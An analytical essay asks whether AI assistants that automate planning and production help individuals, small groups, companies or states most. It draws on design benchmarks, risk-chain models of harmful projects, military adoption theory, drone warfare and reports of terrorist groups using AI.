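# Who gains most from AI that automates planning and production: individuals, small groups, companies or states

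## What it means to gain most

General-purpose AI assistants are programs that write text and software, draw up designs and carry out multi-step computer tasks on request. The same assistant can help with a bridge repair, a fraud or a military campaign, and people disagree about whose power it increases most. Some expect AI to empower individuals and small groups, who could then attempt things that used to take a trained team. Others expect it to strengthen those who are already powerful, meaning governments, large companies and the firms that build the AI.

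In a 2026 GeekWire essay on AI and American democracy, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni collected arguments from pessimists and optimists. The pessimists include the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who think the current path of AI is bad for the economy and for democracy, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who observes that AI mostly makes powerful people more powerful. The optimists include Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, who expects AI to make reasoning abundant, and the economist David Autor, who argues that it can extend expert work to people without elite credentials. Etzioni noticed that the pessimists write about who controls AI and the optimists about who gets to use it, so both can be right. Anyone can use a leading model for $20 a month, while about half a dozen companies own the models and the data centres that train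 them.

Writing about AI's dangers makes a similar distinction between small and large actors. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, lists misuse by each as a separate risk. It focuses mainly on biological and cyber weapons for small actors and on AI-assisted totalitarian rule for large ones. Listing these risks separately does not settle which group AI helps more.

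### What assistants can do in December 2026

In design, assistants read and copy well but still make many mistakes when they have to work out something new. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested seven frontier models (the most capable at the time) on drawings from real bridge and tunnel projects. The best model scored above 90% at answering questions about the drawings and at rebuilding a single printed page as an editable file, but only 48% at designing a new sheet. In that task, the model received an existing sheet and a changed measurement, such as a slab widened from 325 to 350 cm, and had to work out every bar count, length and table entry that changed as a result.

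Tom's Hardware's *Open-source tool designs LEGO builds with more than 2,000 real pieces* (October 2026) describes a tool that lets general AI models write programs to generate complete building plans. When asked for the most beautiful LEGO model it could come up with, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced a 2,175-piece garden with a five-storey pagoda.

Office work has moved in the same direction. Architects and engineers use Revit to model buildings, and its companion Dynamo to automate repetitive jobs by connecting small blocks of logic. *Dynamo 4.2 in Revit 2027.3* (Pierson, 2026), a 15 September post on the product's own blog, shows an assistant that takes a single prompt, places and connects the blocks, sets the inputs, runs the result and reports back. An AI model that acts over many steps like this, using software tools with little human direction, is called an agent.

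### Dual-use, uplift, planning and production

All three abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. An agent that searches software for flaws does the same work for an owner who wants to fix them as for a thief who wants to break in. Whether a project is harmful therefore depends mostly on who runs it and why, which an assistant often cannot see.

Uplift is the increase in what an actor can achieve with an AI tool over what it could achieve without one. For harmful projects, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines it more precisely as the advantage a determined user gains over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Uplift therefore depends heavily on the actor's alternatives. Without the assistant, a beginner would have to spend many hours searching online, while a government laboratory could ask its own specialists. A correct answer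 from the same model may be worth little to the laboratory for that reason, or it may be worth a lot because the laboratory has the equipment to act on it right away.

Developers' promises about uplift tend to focus on beginners. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, OpenAI promised to track whether its models give meaningful help to novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic promised to identify whether its models significantly help individuals deploy weapons of mass harm. Both checks are sensible, but a model could pass them and still greatly increase what a well-staffed organisation can do.

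Planning is the thinking part of a project: research, design, code, scheduling and decisions. Production turns the plan into a working result, by running the software or by making and moving physical things. Nobody has built the pagoda garden, so it is still only a plan. The tool's developer, Carlos Antelo, told Tom's Hardware that collecting thousands of parts would be difficult. The tool keeps pieces from colliding but doesn't check whether the finished model would stand up. In software, planning is most of the job because running a finished program costs very little, so AI that only plans can change computer crime much sooner than it changes anything that needs a workshop.

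A plan also has to be right, and someone has to be able to check that it is. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose building structures while a physics simulator checked each proposal against earthquake and wind codes. They then had a language model judge the proposals instead of the simulator, and changed nothing else. Of the designs the language model accepted, 58% broke the code. An amateur who asks the assistant whether its own design is sound has much less protection than an engineering firm with simulators and people who know how to use them. This is one way equal access to a tool can give unequal results.

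### A ladder of actors

Weak and strong actors differ mainly in six resources: money, skill, staff, computing power, materials and legal authority. A poorly resourced actor is a person or small group with little of these, while a well-resourced actor has most of them.

| Actor | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A computer, a subscription, personal skills and spare time | Staff, equipment, controlled materials |
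| Small group | Several people's skills and savings | Steady funding, specialist facilities |
| Criminal organisation or company | Money, paid staff, suppliers | For the criminals, legal cover; for the company, freedom to ignore the law |
| State | Tax revenue, specialists, laboratories, police and armed forces | In most cases, a leading AI model of its own |
| AI developer | The newest models, researchers, very large computing power | Police, armed forces, the power to compel |

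The top two groups, companies and states, have no strict order. Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Few organisations of any kind, including states, can pay that and also find the people to do the work. Yet developers must obey the laws of the states where they operate.

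Legal authority is easy to overlook because those who have it don't have to buy it. Etzioni's essay in GeekWire cites a study of China which found that local unrest led governments to buy facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases suppressed later unrest. A private person with the same software could not connect it to street cameras or send police.

Skill does not always increase with resources. A lone individual may be a trained biologist, while a rich criminal gang may employ nobody with a science degree. Much of the evidence compares novices with experts, so those results do not always show how poor actors compare with rich ones.

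### Four measures of gain

Even with the actors fixed, "gains most" has several meanings, which can lead to opposite answers. In an invented example, a harmful project has a 1% chance of success when a novice tries it and a 50% chance when an expert does. AI raises the novice's chance to 10% and the expert's to 80%. Each of 1,000 novices and 5 experts tries once. A novice who succeeds does 1 unit of harm, and an expert who succeeds does 100.

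| Measure | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of new chance to old | 10 | 1.6 | Novices |
| Rise in percentage points | 9 | 30 | Experts |
| Added successes, whole group | 90 | 1.5 | Novices |
| Added expected harm, whole group | 90 units | 150 units | Experts |

The last two rows come from simple multiplication:

added harm = number who try × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

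The novices add 1,000 × 0.09 × 1 = 90 units of harm, and the experts add 5 × 0.30 × 100 = 150. The result is sensitive to the inputs. With three experts instead of five, the two groups would add the same amount of harm.

The ratio can mislead because it favours whoever starts near zero. An expert who already succeeds half the time can at most double that rate. Comparing failure rates reverses the ranking, because the novice's falls only from 99% to 90%, while the expert's falls from 50% to 20%. A headline could accurately describe these figures as AI making beginners ten times as dangerous or as AI removing most of an expert's remaining obstacles.

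Both camps in the dispute could feel vindicated by these totals. Before AI, the novices cause 10 units of expected harm and the experts 250. Afterwards, the novices cause 100 and the experts 400. The novices' share of the total rises from about 4% to 20%, but the experts still account for most of the harm and most of the increase.

Each measure suits a different purpose. The ratio shows how much a lack of skill still holds people back. Percentage points matter to a single actor deciding whether a project is worth attempting. A police force needs the number of successes, because it has to handle each one as a case, and a government deciding where to spend on prevention would want expected harm. The same measures work for good projects if benefit replaces harm, so a small firm may see a very large gain by ratio while a large competitor takes most of the new income.

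Real cases are harder than the invented example. The example uses one chance of success for a whole project, but a real project is a series of steps that must all succeed. Everyone in the example also has the same AI, whereas some developers offer certain products only to organisations they have vetted.

### Where the worry comes from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out this worry before the chatbots appeared. It followed a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017, and Amodei was one of its 26 authors. The paper argued that a trained AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and that copies of it can do the task many more times. If attacks become cheaper, more actors can afford them, those who already could can attack much more often, and targets that were once too minor become worthwhile. The main example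 was spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker studies one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. The research and writing take skilled labour, so automating them would let newcomers attempt the fraud and let practised fraudsters work on a mass scale. Brundage and colleagues added that anonymity and distance from the victim might make people more willing to attack. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

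Their argument concerns the number of attempts, which the invented example held fixed. Suppose AI also lets each of the five experts try twice. Their expected successes then rise from 2.5 to 8, and the added harm is 550 units instead of 150. For the novices to add as much, about 5,600 of them would have to try, up from 1,000. Which change is more likely is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between email fraud and anything that needs a laboratory.

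Eight years later, AI-assisted attacks by both individuals and state-linked groups are on record. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, and that groups linked to states use AI to study known software flaws and write code for hacking tools. On biological and chemical weapons, they describe, without taking a side, an unresolved debate about whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experienced malicious people more efficient or mainly enable novices.

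Part of the reason is that the evidence is hard to get. A realistic study of weapons development could break national security law or an international treaty, so researchers often test people on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Data on what states do with AI is often classified. It is much easier to recruit volunteers with no laboratory experience than to observe a government programme, and that alone means the public evidence is likely to cover novices better than states. The report's evidence also stops in December 2025, and the models it lists, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than the current ones.

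The choice between novices and experts may also be too simple. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey that puts questions to a panel in repeated rounds) of 272 experts, describes two ways AI could help, by letting non-experts make existing weapons and by helping experts make new ones. If that is right, AI could also change how much harm an expert's success causes. In the invented example, doubling that harm would add the same amount to the total as doubling the experts' attempts.

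## Break the project into steps and find the hardest one left

Listing a project's steps and assessing each one separately shows where the project would get stuck, which a single estimate of its overall chance of success cannot. Suppose a village group wants to build a small clinic. It has to agree on a brief (what the building is for and which rooms it needs), produce drawings, check that the structure will stand, get a permit, raise the money, buy materials, find builders and pass an inspection. The project fails if any one of these steps fails.

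| Step | What AI can take on | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Questions for the client, a written summary | Choosing what the clinic should offer |
| Drawings | First drafts, simple changes | Catching errors on a crowded sheet |
| Structural check | Setting up and running the calculation | Confirming that the calculation describes the real building |
| Permit | Comparing the design with written rules | The authority's decision |
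| Finance | Budgets and loan applications | The money |
| Materials | Lists and orders | Making and delivering the goods |
| Labour | Schedules and instructions | The work on site |
| Inspection | Checklists and reports | The visit and the legal approval |

### How well AI does the design steps

Agents can now turn a brief into a finished design, though they don't always follow the brief. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) gave two agents 35 briefs from general design work and ran them under 43 conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 43 conditions, and Anthropic's Claude Code completed 35. In the 28 conditions that could be compared, an AI judge flagged breaches of the client's requirements in 11 of Astra's results and 5 of Claude's. No human expert confirmed those flags, so the counts are rough.

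A drawing can also meet a request without being usable. Specialised floor-plan generators now place rooms next to each other as requested almost without error. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (Shao, 2026) tested the shapes of the rooms instead, using a narrowness limit that 5% of real built apartments fail. House-GAN++, a generator published in 2021, failed the same test on 33.7% of its plans. A plan that fails is unusual but could still be buildable, since the test also rejected a real apartment because its kitchen was 1.3 metres wide.

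General assistants have trouble with changes that affect other parts of a building. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on single operations on small digital building models, such as adding a wall or deleting a door. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 50%. It scored 81% at creating elements but 19% at deleting them, because removing a door properly also means removing the opening it sat in. It scored 38% on areas, volumes and other quantities, which cost estimates depend on.

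Opus 4.6 is several releases old, and newer models would probably do better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance commissions. Human judges rated Opus 4.6's work as good as the paid professional's on about 4% of projects and Fable 5's on 15.8%, though better supporting software accounts for part of the rise. One commission asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5's version was the best of the three new models' but still not acceptable as finished work. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a client would have noticed only by opening the 3D file.

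Reading drawings is also hard for AI. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in real construction drawings and asked agents to find them. In one task, agents scored 100% on errors that a text search could reveal, but 5% when they had to follow a line from a note to the part it described. The comparison covers only 12 planted errors, and several of the researchers work for Nomic, which supplies some of the tools in the study.

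The structural check has improved fastest because researchers stopped having language models do the calculations. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 repeatedly on eight beam problems. The model seemed to understand the mechanics, but its numbers were too unreliable for engineering, so the researchers had it write code for analysis software, which did the calculation. By April 2026, the system in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) could set up building frames in three engineering programs, succeeding in at least nine of ten attempts at every question. Two months later, *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) reported 90% average accuracy on ten three-dimensional frames. Its procedure lets a person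 review the generated structural model before the analysis runs, but this helps only if that person would notice errors such as a missing support.

For the permit, *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had AI models write programs that check a digital building against ten real rules. The researchers work for a government agency in Singapore, where projects must satisfy thousands of such rules. When the models worked from the rule alone, their programs averaged 47% accuracy. The average rose to 85% when a team of agents could plan the program, test it on an example with known answers and revise it up to 30 times. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes it for others to run), reached 95% for about $1.20 per rule. But experts first had to turn each rule into unambiguous logic and label the example building, and a small firm would find those experts much harder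 to afford than the computing.

In finance, materials, labour and inspection, AI mostly does the paperwork, and it does some of it poorly. For instance, builders send designers documents about the products they plan to install. When Mankodiya and colleagues had agents check such documents against the drawings and specifications, the best score was 23 out of 100, and the agents raised many false alarms. Even if AI did all the paperwork perfectly, the village would still need a loan and workers to do the building.

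An actor's limiting step is the one it is least likely to complete. For a village that wants a clinic but has no architect, that may have been the drawings. Once drawings are cheap, it may be finance, in which case the village has good drawings but still no clinic. A hospital company with cash and a regular builder had no such obstacle, so faster drawings let it open its clinic sooner.

### Software leaves fewer steps over

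Suppose the village also wants a website where patients can book appointments. According to OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can create a website, check that its features work, install and test software, and troubleshoot problems it sees on the screen. Planning and production are nearly the same step here, because the village has its website once the code runs. It still needs a web address, a paid server and someone to answer the bookings, but these are small tasks compared with buying land or pouring concrete.

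Software also gives an agent quick feedback. Mankodiya and colleagues note that coding agents can search files, edit them and verify the result, which lets them correct their own mistakes. An agent can't run a construction drawing to see whether the building works. How long a job takes a person is also a poor guide to which steps AI will remove. The Center for AI Safety reports that current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but still can't do other work that a professional does quickly.

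Agents still fail at some computer work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. But little is usually lost when an attempt on a computer fails, and the agent can try again immediately.

### Counting actors and steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, applied this kind of reasoning to biological attacks. They asked whether the many actors with few resources pose a greater risk than the few powerful ones. They modeled a harmful project as a risk chain, a series of steps that must all succeed.

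The chain has N steps, and an actor's chance of passing each one rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. At the bottom of the curve, the chance is close to zero and a little extra power hardly changes it. In the middle it climbs steeply, and near the top it levels off just below certainty. Power itself follows a power law, a pattern in which each doubling of power leaves the same fraction of actors, say a quarter. There are then very many weak actors and a handful of very strong ones. If the steps are equally hard and independent of one another, the expected result at any level of power is:

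expected successes = number of actors × (chance per step)^N

*Who Should We Fear More* finds that the likely perpetrator of an attack is powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because a small disadvantage at each step compounds. In an invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.2 chance of passing each step, 10 strong actors each have a 0.9 chance, and everyone tries once.

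| Steps still uncertain | Weak actors' expected successes | Strong actors' expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |
| 3, one of them at 0.0001 for weak actors | 0.04 | 7.3 |

With six steps, the strong group produces about nine in ten successes. If AI makes three of the steps certain to succeed for everyone, the weak group's successes rise 125-fold and the strong group's by little more than a third, so the weak group then produces about nine in ten. Sandberg and Nelson found the same reversal in their model, where weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of necessary steps falls.

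Weak actors outnumber strong ones by 1,000 to 1, but a strong actor is 4.5 times as likely to pass each step. That advantage multiplies to about 410 over four steps, which is too small to offset the weak actors' numbers, and to about 1,850 over five, which is large enough. Removing one step from a chain of five therefore changes which group leads, but removing one from a chain of ten would not.

These calculations assume that AI makes a step certain to succeed, and the building studies give little reason to expect that yet. If AI raised weak actors' chance at each of the three steps only from 0.2 to 0.5, and did nothing for strong actors, the totals would be 10 successes for the weak and 5.3 for the strong. The weak would still have more successes, but only an eighth as many as in the row with 80 and 7.3. Even in that row, the two groups would do about equal harm if a strong actor's success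 did 11 times as much harm as a weak actor's.

### One very hard step

Sandberg and Nelson also considered steps of unequal difficulty and found that the hardest step limits actors most. The last row of the table shows an extreme case. AI has removed three steps, but a weak actor's chance of success at one of the remaining three is 0.0001, so the weak group's total drops from 80 to 0.04.

The chance of completing a project can never exceed the chance at its hardest step, however much AI helps with the others. If AI made the weak actors' two easier steps certain, all 10,000 of them together could still expect only one success. Raising the chance at the hardest step from 0.0001 to 0.001 would multiply the expected total by ten, while perfecting one of the easier steps would multiply it by five at most. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model matters for weak actors should look first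 at whether it helps with the hardest step, because its other strengths may change very little.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argued that for the most far-reaching biological harm, one late step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it. The step requires slow and expensive data collection, which the actor has to repeat whenever the design changes. Computing can't replace data that nobody has gathered, so in Montague's view AI doesn't make this step easier. Only an actor who intends harm and has large resources could complete it. Montague doubts that many states would want to, as they have easier ways to fight wars, and worries most about organisations rich enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice.

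Montague reads the 2020 paper as attributing most of the danger to weak actors. The paper's abstract attributes it to powerful actors unless the chain of steps is short, so the two works disagree less than Montague's reply suggests. Montague adds an estimate of how hard the hardest step is. The reply starts from the absence of empirical data, so this estimate rests on argument.

The claim that strong actors are the more likely culprits would hold even if Montague's estimate were far too high. In the invented example, the weak group falls behind once one of its three remaining steps is about 11 times as hard as the others, meaning a chance of success of 0.018 instead of 0.2. Montague's advice to governments depends more on the estimate. Montague recommends less control over who can get biological tools and more intelligence work to detect the large traces that the hard step leaves. This makes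 sense only if the weak group's expected total is close to zero, and at 11 times the difficulty it would still be about seven successes, which a government would hardly want to ignore.

The argument also covers only projects that include the hard step, and someone content with a smaller result may be able to leave it out. Knowing the steps for one kind of weapon is also of little help in assessing another, as Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since pointed out. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes them as saying that the technical steps for explosives, chemical weapons and non-transmissible biological agents are distinct from those for pandemic viruses. They also think that AI companies' focus on a lone terrorist with a virus leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

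### What the multiplication assumes

The formula treats the steps as independent, but someone who is good at one technical step is often good at others. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 weak actors are skilled, with a 0.9 chance of passing each step, and the rest are slightly worse, keeping the group's average at 0.2. Over six steps, the group's expected successes rise from 0.64 to about 54, nearly all from the skilled 100. An average score for novices can therefore miss the few people most likely to succeed.

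Mistakes in different steps are also linked. If the clinic's drawings give the wrong thickness for a floor slab, the structural model and the cost estimate will probably repeat the error. When an actor uses one assistant for every step, a single misunderstanding may run through the whole project, and having another AI judge the work only partly helps. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on GPT-5.5's freelance work, the judge passed 17.9% of the projects, while human judges passed 6.25%.

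The example also assumes that everyone tries exactly once, whatever their chances. In practice, people are more likely to attempt what they think they can do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) allows for this by multiplying the number of people in each group by the shares who have the skill, would escape detection and would try. One scenario, with much more helpful AI, doubles the share who would try in the two less skilled groups and leaves it unchanged in the most skilled. These shares are judgements, and nobody has measured them. Doubling the attempts in the invented example would raise the weak group's successes from 80 to 160.

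Attackers can also change their plans. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a criticism of an official 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment for modelling terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. Real adversaries respond to what defenders do and to what they expect defenders to do next. An attacker who meets a very hard step may look for a project without one. Making a step harder then helps less than the formula predicts, unless the alternatives are hard too.

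Retrying individual steps changes the numbers more than anything else. An actor with a 0.2 chance of passing a step has a 0.89 chance if allowed ten independent tries, almost the same as a strong actor's single try. If all 10,000 weak actors could do this at each of the six steps, their expected number of successes would rise from 0.64 to about 5,000. Ten tries at the whole project would raise it only to 6.4, because each failure means repeating the steps already completed. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a method that multiplies how often someone starts a sequence of events by its chance of completion and the harm that follows. That method can count new attempts at the whole project as additional starts, but it has to include retries within a step in the chance of completion.

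Retrying a step requires a way to tell that the last attempt failed and enough resources for another. Both are often easy to get in software. The agents in the study by Anand and colleagues could revise a program 30 times because they had an example with known answers to test it on. In construction, a failed attempt uses up concrete and wages, and the fault may not show for years. Retries therefore help weak actors most in software work, while in physical work they favour whoever can pay for the failures.

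Finally, the formula leaves out the option of paying someone else to complete a step. The village group can hire an engineer instead of learning structural engineering. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 weak actors could pay someone to complete the step that they have only a 0.0001 chance of completing themselves. Those 100 would each have two steps left, with a 0.2 chance of completing each one. Together they could expect 4 successes, a hundred times as many as all 10,000 could expect without paying for help. Underground markets for AI hacking tools suggest that some steps in computer crime are already for sale. The village mostly needs money to hire help, but the buyer of a harmful service also has to find a seller who won't refuse, cheat or go to the police.

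## Check what still takes money, machines and organisation

An actor that can afford a new technology may still be unable to use it. A hospital company could buy design software for every office and still draw its clinics the old way, because the software is of little use until staff learn new skills and divide the work differently. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposes an adoption-capacity theory, under which adopting a new way of fighting takes both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how the adopter recruits, trains and operates. On this theory, costly innovations that require deep reorganisation stay with a few rich or adaptable actors, while cheap ones that require little reorganisation spread.

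A military innovation can require a lot of money but little organisational change, or the reverse, as the cases in Albert Chavez's review of Horowitz's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly* show. Aircraft-carrier warfare requires both, so most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, and Horowitz expects their cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain experience. Suicide bombing costs little but depends heavily on how a group is organised. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

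Being established can therefore be a handicap. When Britain introduced the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, Germany gained on it because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. Horowitz used an armed group's age to measure how hard the group would find change. Critics writing for H-Diplo, a forum for scholars of international history, argued that size was a better measure. By either measure, a new group of ten people should adapt to AI faster than a defence ministry.

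### Inventions that reached small groups

The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin has studied inventions that spread, most fully in the 2019 book *Power to the People*. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, such as the nuclear age, governments and scientific elites can limit access because the technology needs capital, is hard to develop and stays secret. In an open one, companies sell the technology to anyone and hobbyists find new uses for it. Cronin thinks today's digital tools are more like dynamite than nuclear weapons.

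Civil engineers used dynamite before anarchists used it in bombings around the world. In *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book, Hammes (2020) writes that Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that attackers depended on a nearby supply, although the factories may also have been close to the cities where the attackers and their targets lived. The Kalashnikov rifle spread in a similar way, from factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China. It was cheap, simple and reliable enough for small units to match government troops at close range. In both cases, small groups obtained a finished product that industry or a state had made.

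Cronin concluded from such cases that violent groups are attracted to technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, effective, and useful for many purposes. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of the book, Deborah Avant objected that almost all of these features also help people with good aims, and that new technology also enables harmful action by states. A cheap technology may therefore reach weak actors without helping them more than it helps strong ones.

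### How AI assistants do on both tests

| Technology | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | Very high | High | A few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, but falling | Low | A few states |
| Dynamite | Low | Low | Individuals and small groups |
| AI assistant, digital project | Low | Low for one person, high for a large institution | Almost anyone with a computer |
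| AI assistant, physical project | Whatever the machines and materials cost | Depends on the project | Mostly those who can already build |

For digital projects, almost anyone can meet Horowitz's two requirements. Subscriptions are cheap, and one person can start using an assistant today without anyone's approval. Assistants also have most of the features on Cronin's list. AI is therefore an open technology for users, but it remains closed for developers because few organisations can build a leading model.

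Large institutions have more trouble reorganising. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes eight kinds of barrier, including culture, bureaucracy and testing. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, illustrates the pace of change with the US Army's fitness test, which took twelve years to replace.

A slow adopter can still gain a great deal once it adopts AI. The US military uses a system called Maven to find and process targets. According to an official's account reported by Steckler, image-recognition software raised Maven's output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. The figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that finding targets was no longer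 the limiting step. Steckler also points out that faster targeting had not brought strategic success.

The assistant is just as cheap to use in a physical project, but whatever it recommends still has to be bought or built. Steckler expects a war for national survival to remove most of the barriers to military AI, since commanders would accept new tools and officials would hurry their reviews. Some technical and industrial barriers would remain. Mass-producing autonomous drones, for example, would require substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes don't exist yet. If the world's richest military can't make up for a missing factory at short notice by spending more, a small group with a good plan probably can't either.

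### Small forces and states with cheap drones

Drones are an example of a cheap technology that reached small groups first and that states later produced in bulk. In 2017, the Islamic State attacked Iraqi forces with commercial and homemade drones. Hammes writes that it flew 70 missions in 24 hours and nearly halted Iraqi military movement. For a group with no air force, this was an enormous gain relative to what it could do before.

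States have since applied the same idea on an industrial scale. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (March 2026), Horowitz and Kahn call large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons "precise mass". Iran's long-range Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, and Russia has advertised a goal of building up to 1,000 of its own version a day. At Iranian prices, that would cost $7 billion to $18 billion a year. Only a state could afford such a programme, though a criminal organisation could afford a single drone.

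Quantity matters because defences stop only a share of each attack. Horowitz and Kahn report that Ukraine's defenders can often shoot down up to 80% of a barrage. At that rate, an attacker who launches 50 drones gets 10 through, and one who launches 1,000 gets 200. The larger attack also uses up more of the defender's interceptors. An advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and may be used against a drone worth $35,000.

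AI adds to this advantage of scale. Steckler describes a Ukrainian company that supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler also cites research in which AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If the module improves every drone equally, an army with 100 times as many drones gets 100 times as many extra hits from it.

Once mass production began, states gained more than small groups in total, and weaker states narrowed the gap with stronger ones. Iran and Ukraine became able to strike at long range without a large air force. The United States copied Iran's Shahed drone and had its own version in service within 18 months, but it spends less than 0.5% of its defence budget on fielding weapons of this kind. Horowitz and Kahn think the strongest countries could benefit just as much if they invested.

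Global counts can't confirm this ranking. According to a Hoover Institution essay, more than 90 countries and numerous non-state groups operate drones. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports a 115-fold rise in recorded drone strikes between 2018 and 2025, by 565 armed groups. The 565 include national militaries as well as criminals and insurgents, and a small group with a single strike counts the same as Russia.

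### A rich group that still fell short

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1990s, had many of the resources that small groups lack, including tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, and scientists and engineers among its members. *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* (Bleek) calls its biological programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run, but the programme failed. The cult's best-known attack, with a chemical agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 13 people, far fewer than its leaders had hoped.

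Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not put the cult off, so a lack of persistence doesn't explain its results either. In a 2011 study published by the think tank CNAS, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy for the leaders to start and fund weapons programmes, but distorted the work and the group's judgement of how well it was going. In Horowitz's terms, Aum could meet the cost but lacked the organisation.

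An AI assistant might have supplied some of the knowledge that Aum's members lacked. It could also have told them that their work was failing, but the leaders would still have had to accept this and let people act on it. Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI may help today's terrorist groups plan, but that advanced operations also depend on trust, coordination, secrecy and experience, which software doesn't provide. They expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, but no great increase in highly sophisticated attacks.

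The Aum cult failed despite having money and scientists, so these aren't always enough. It is only one case, though, and can't show how other groups would fare.

### What violent groups have chosen so far

Most violent groups never attempt anything that ambitious. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) that terrorists tend to adopt new communication technology early but prefer weapons that are cheap, easy and already at hand. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious capability. Governments have warned of destructive cyberattacks by terrorists since at least 2009, but nobody has confidently attributed one to a terrorist organisation.

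Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but they find limited evidence that it significantly improves what groups can do in an attack. They also point out that access is less universal than it may seem to people in rich countries. In Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, only 13% of people used the internet in 2025.

Their article, published in May 2026, cites the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer's remark that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI, because they had no need for it. In July, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a field study that found the opposite in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an insurgent movement with two main factions. Both factions were using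 AI for planning, weapons support and security.

The tools were cheap, but the groups had to organise themselves to use them. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the factions set up AI teams of between five and 20 people. The Islamic State, which is allied with one faction, sent trainers from about 2023 and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Leaders let only trusted, trained operators use the tools, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). An individual without such a network would have to learn alone, but wouldn't need anyone's permission.

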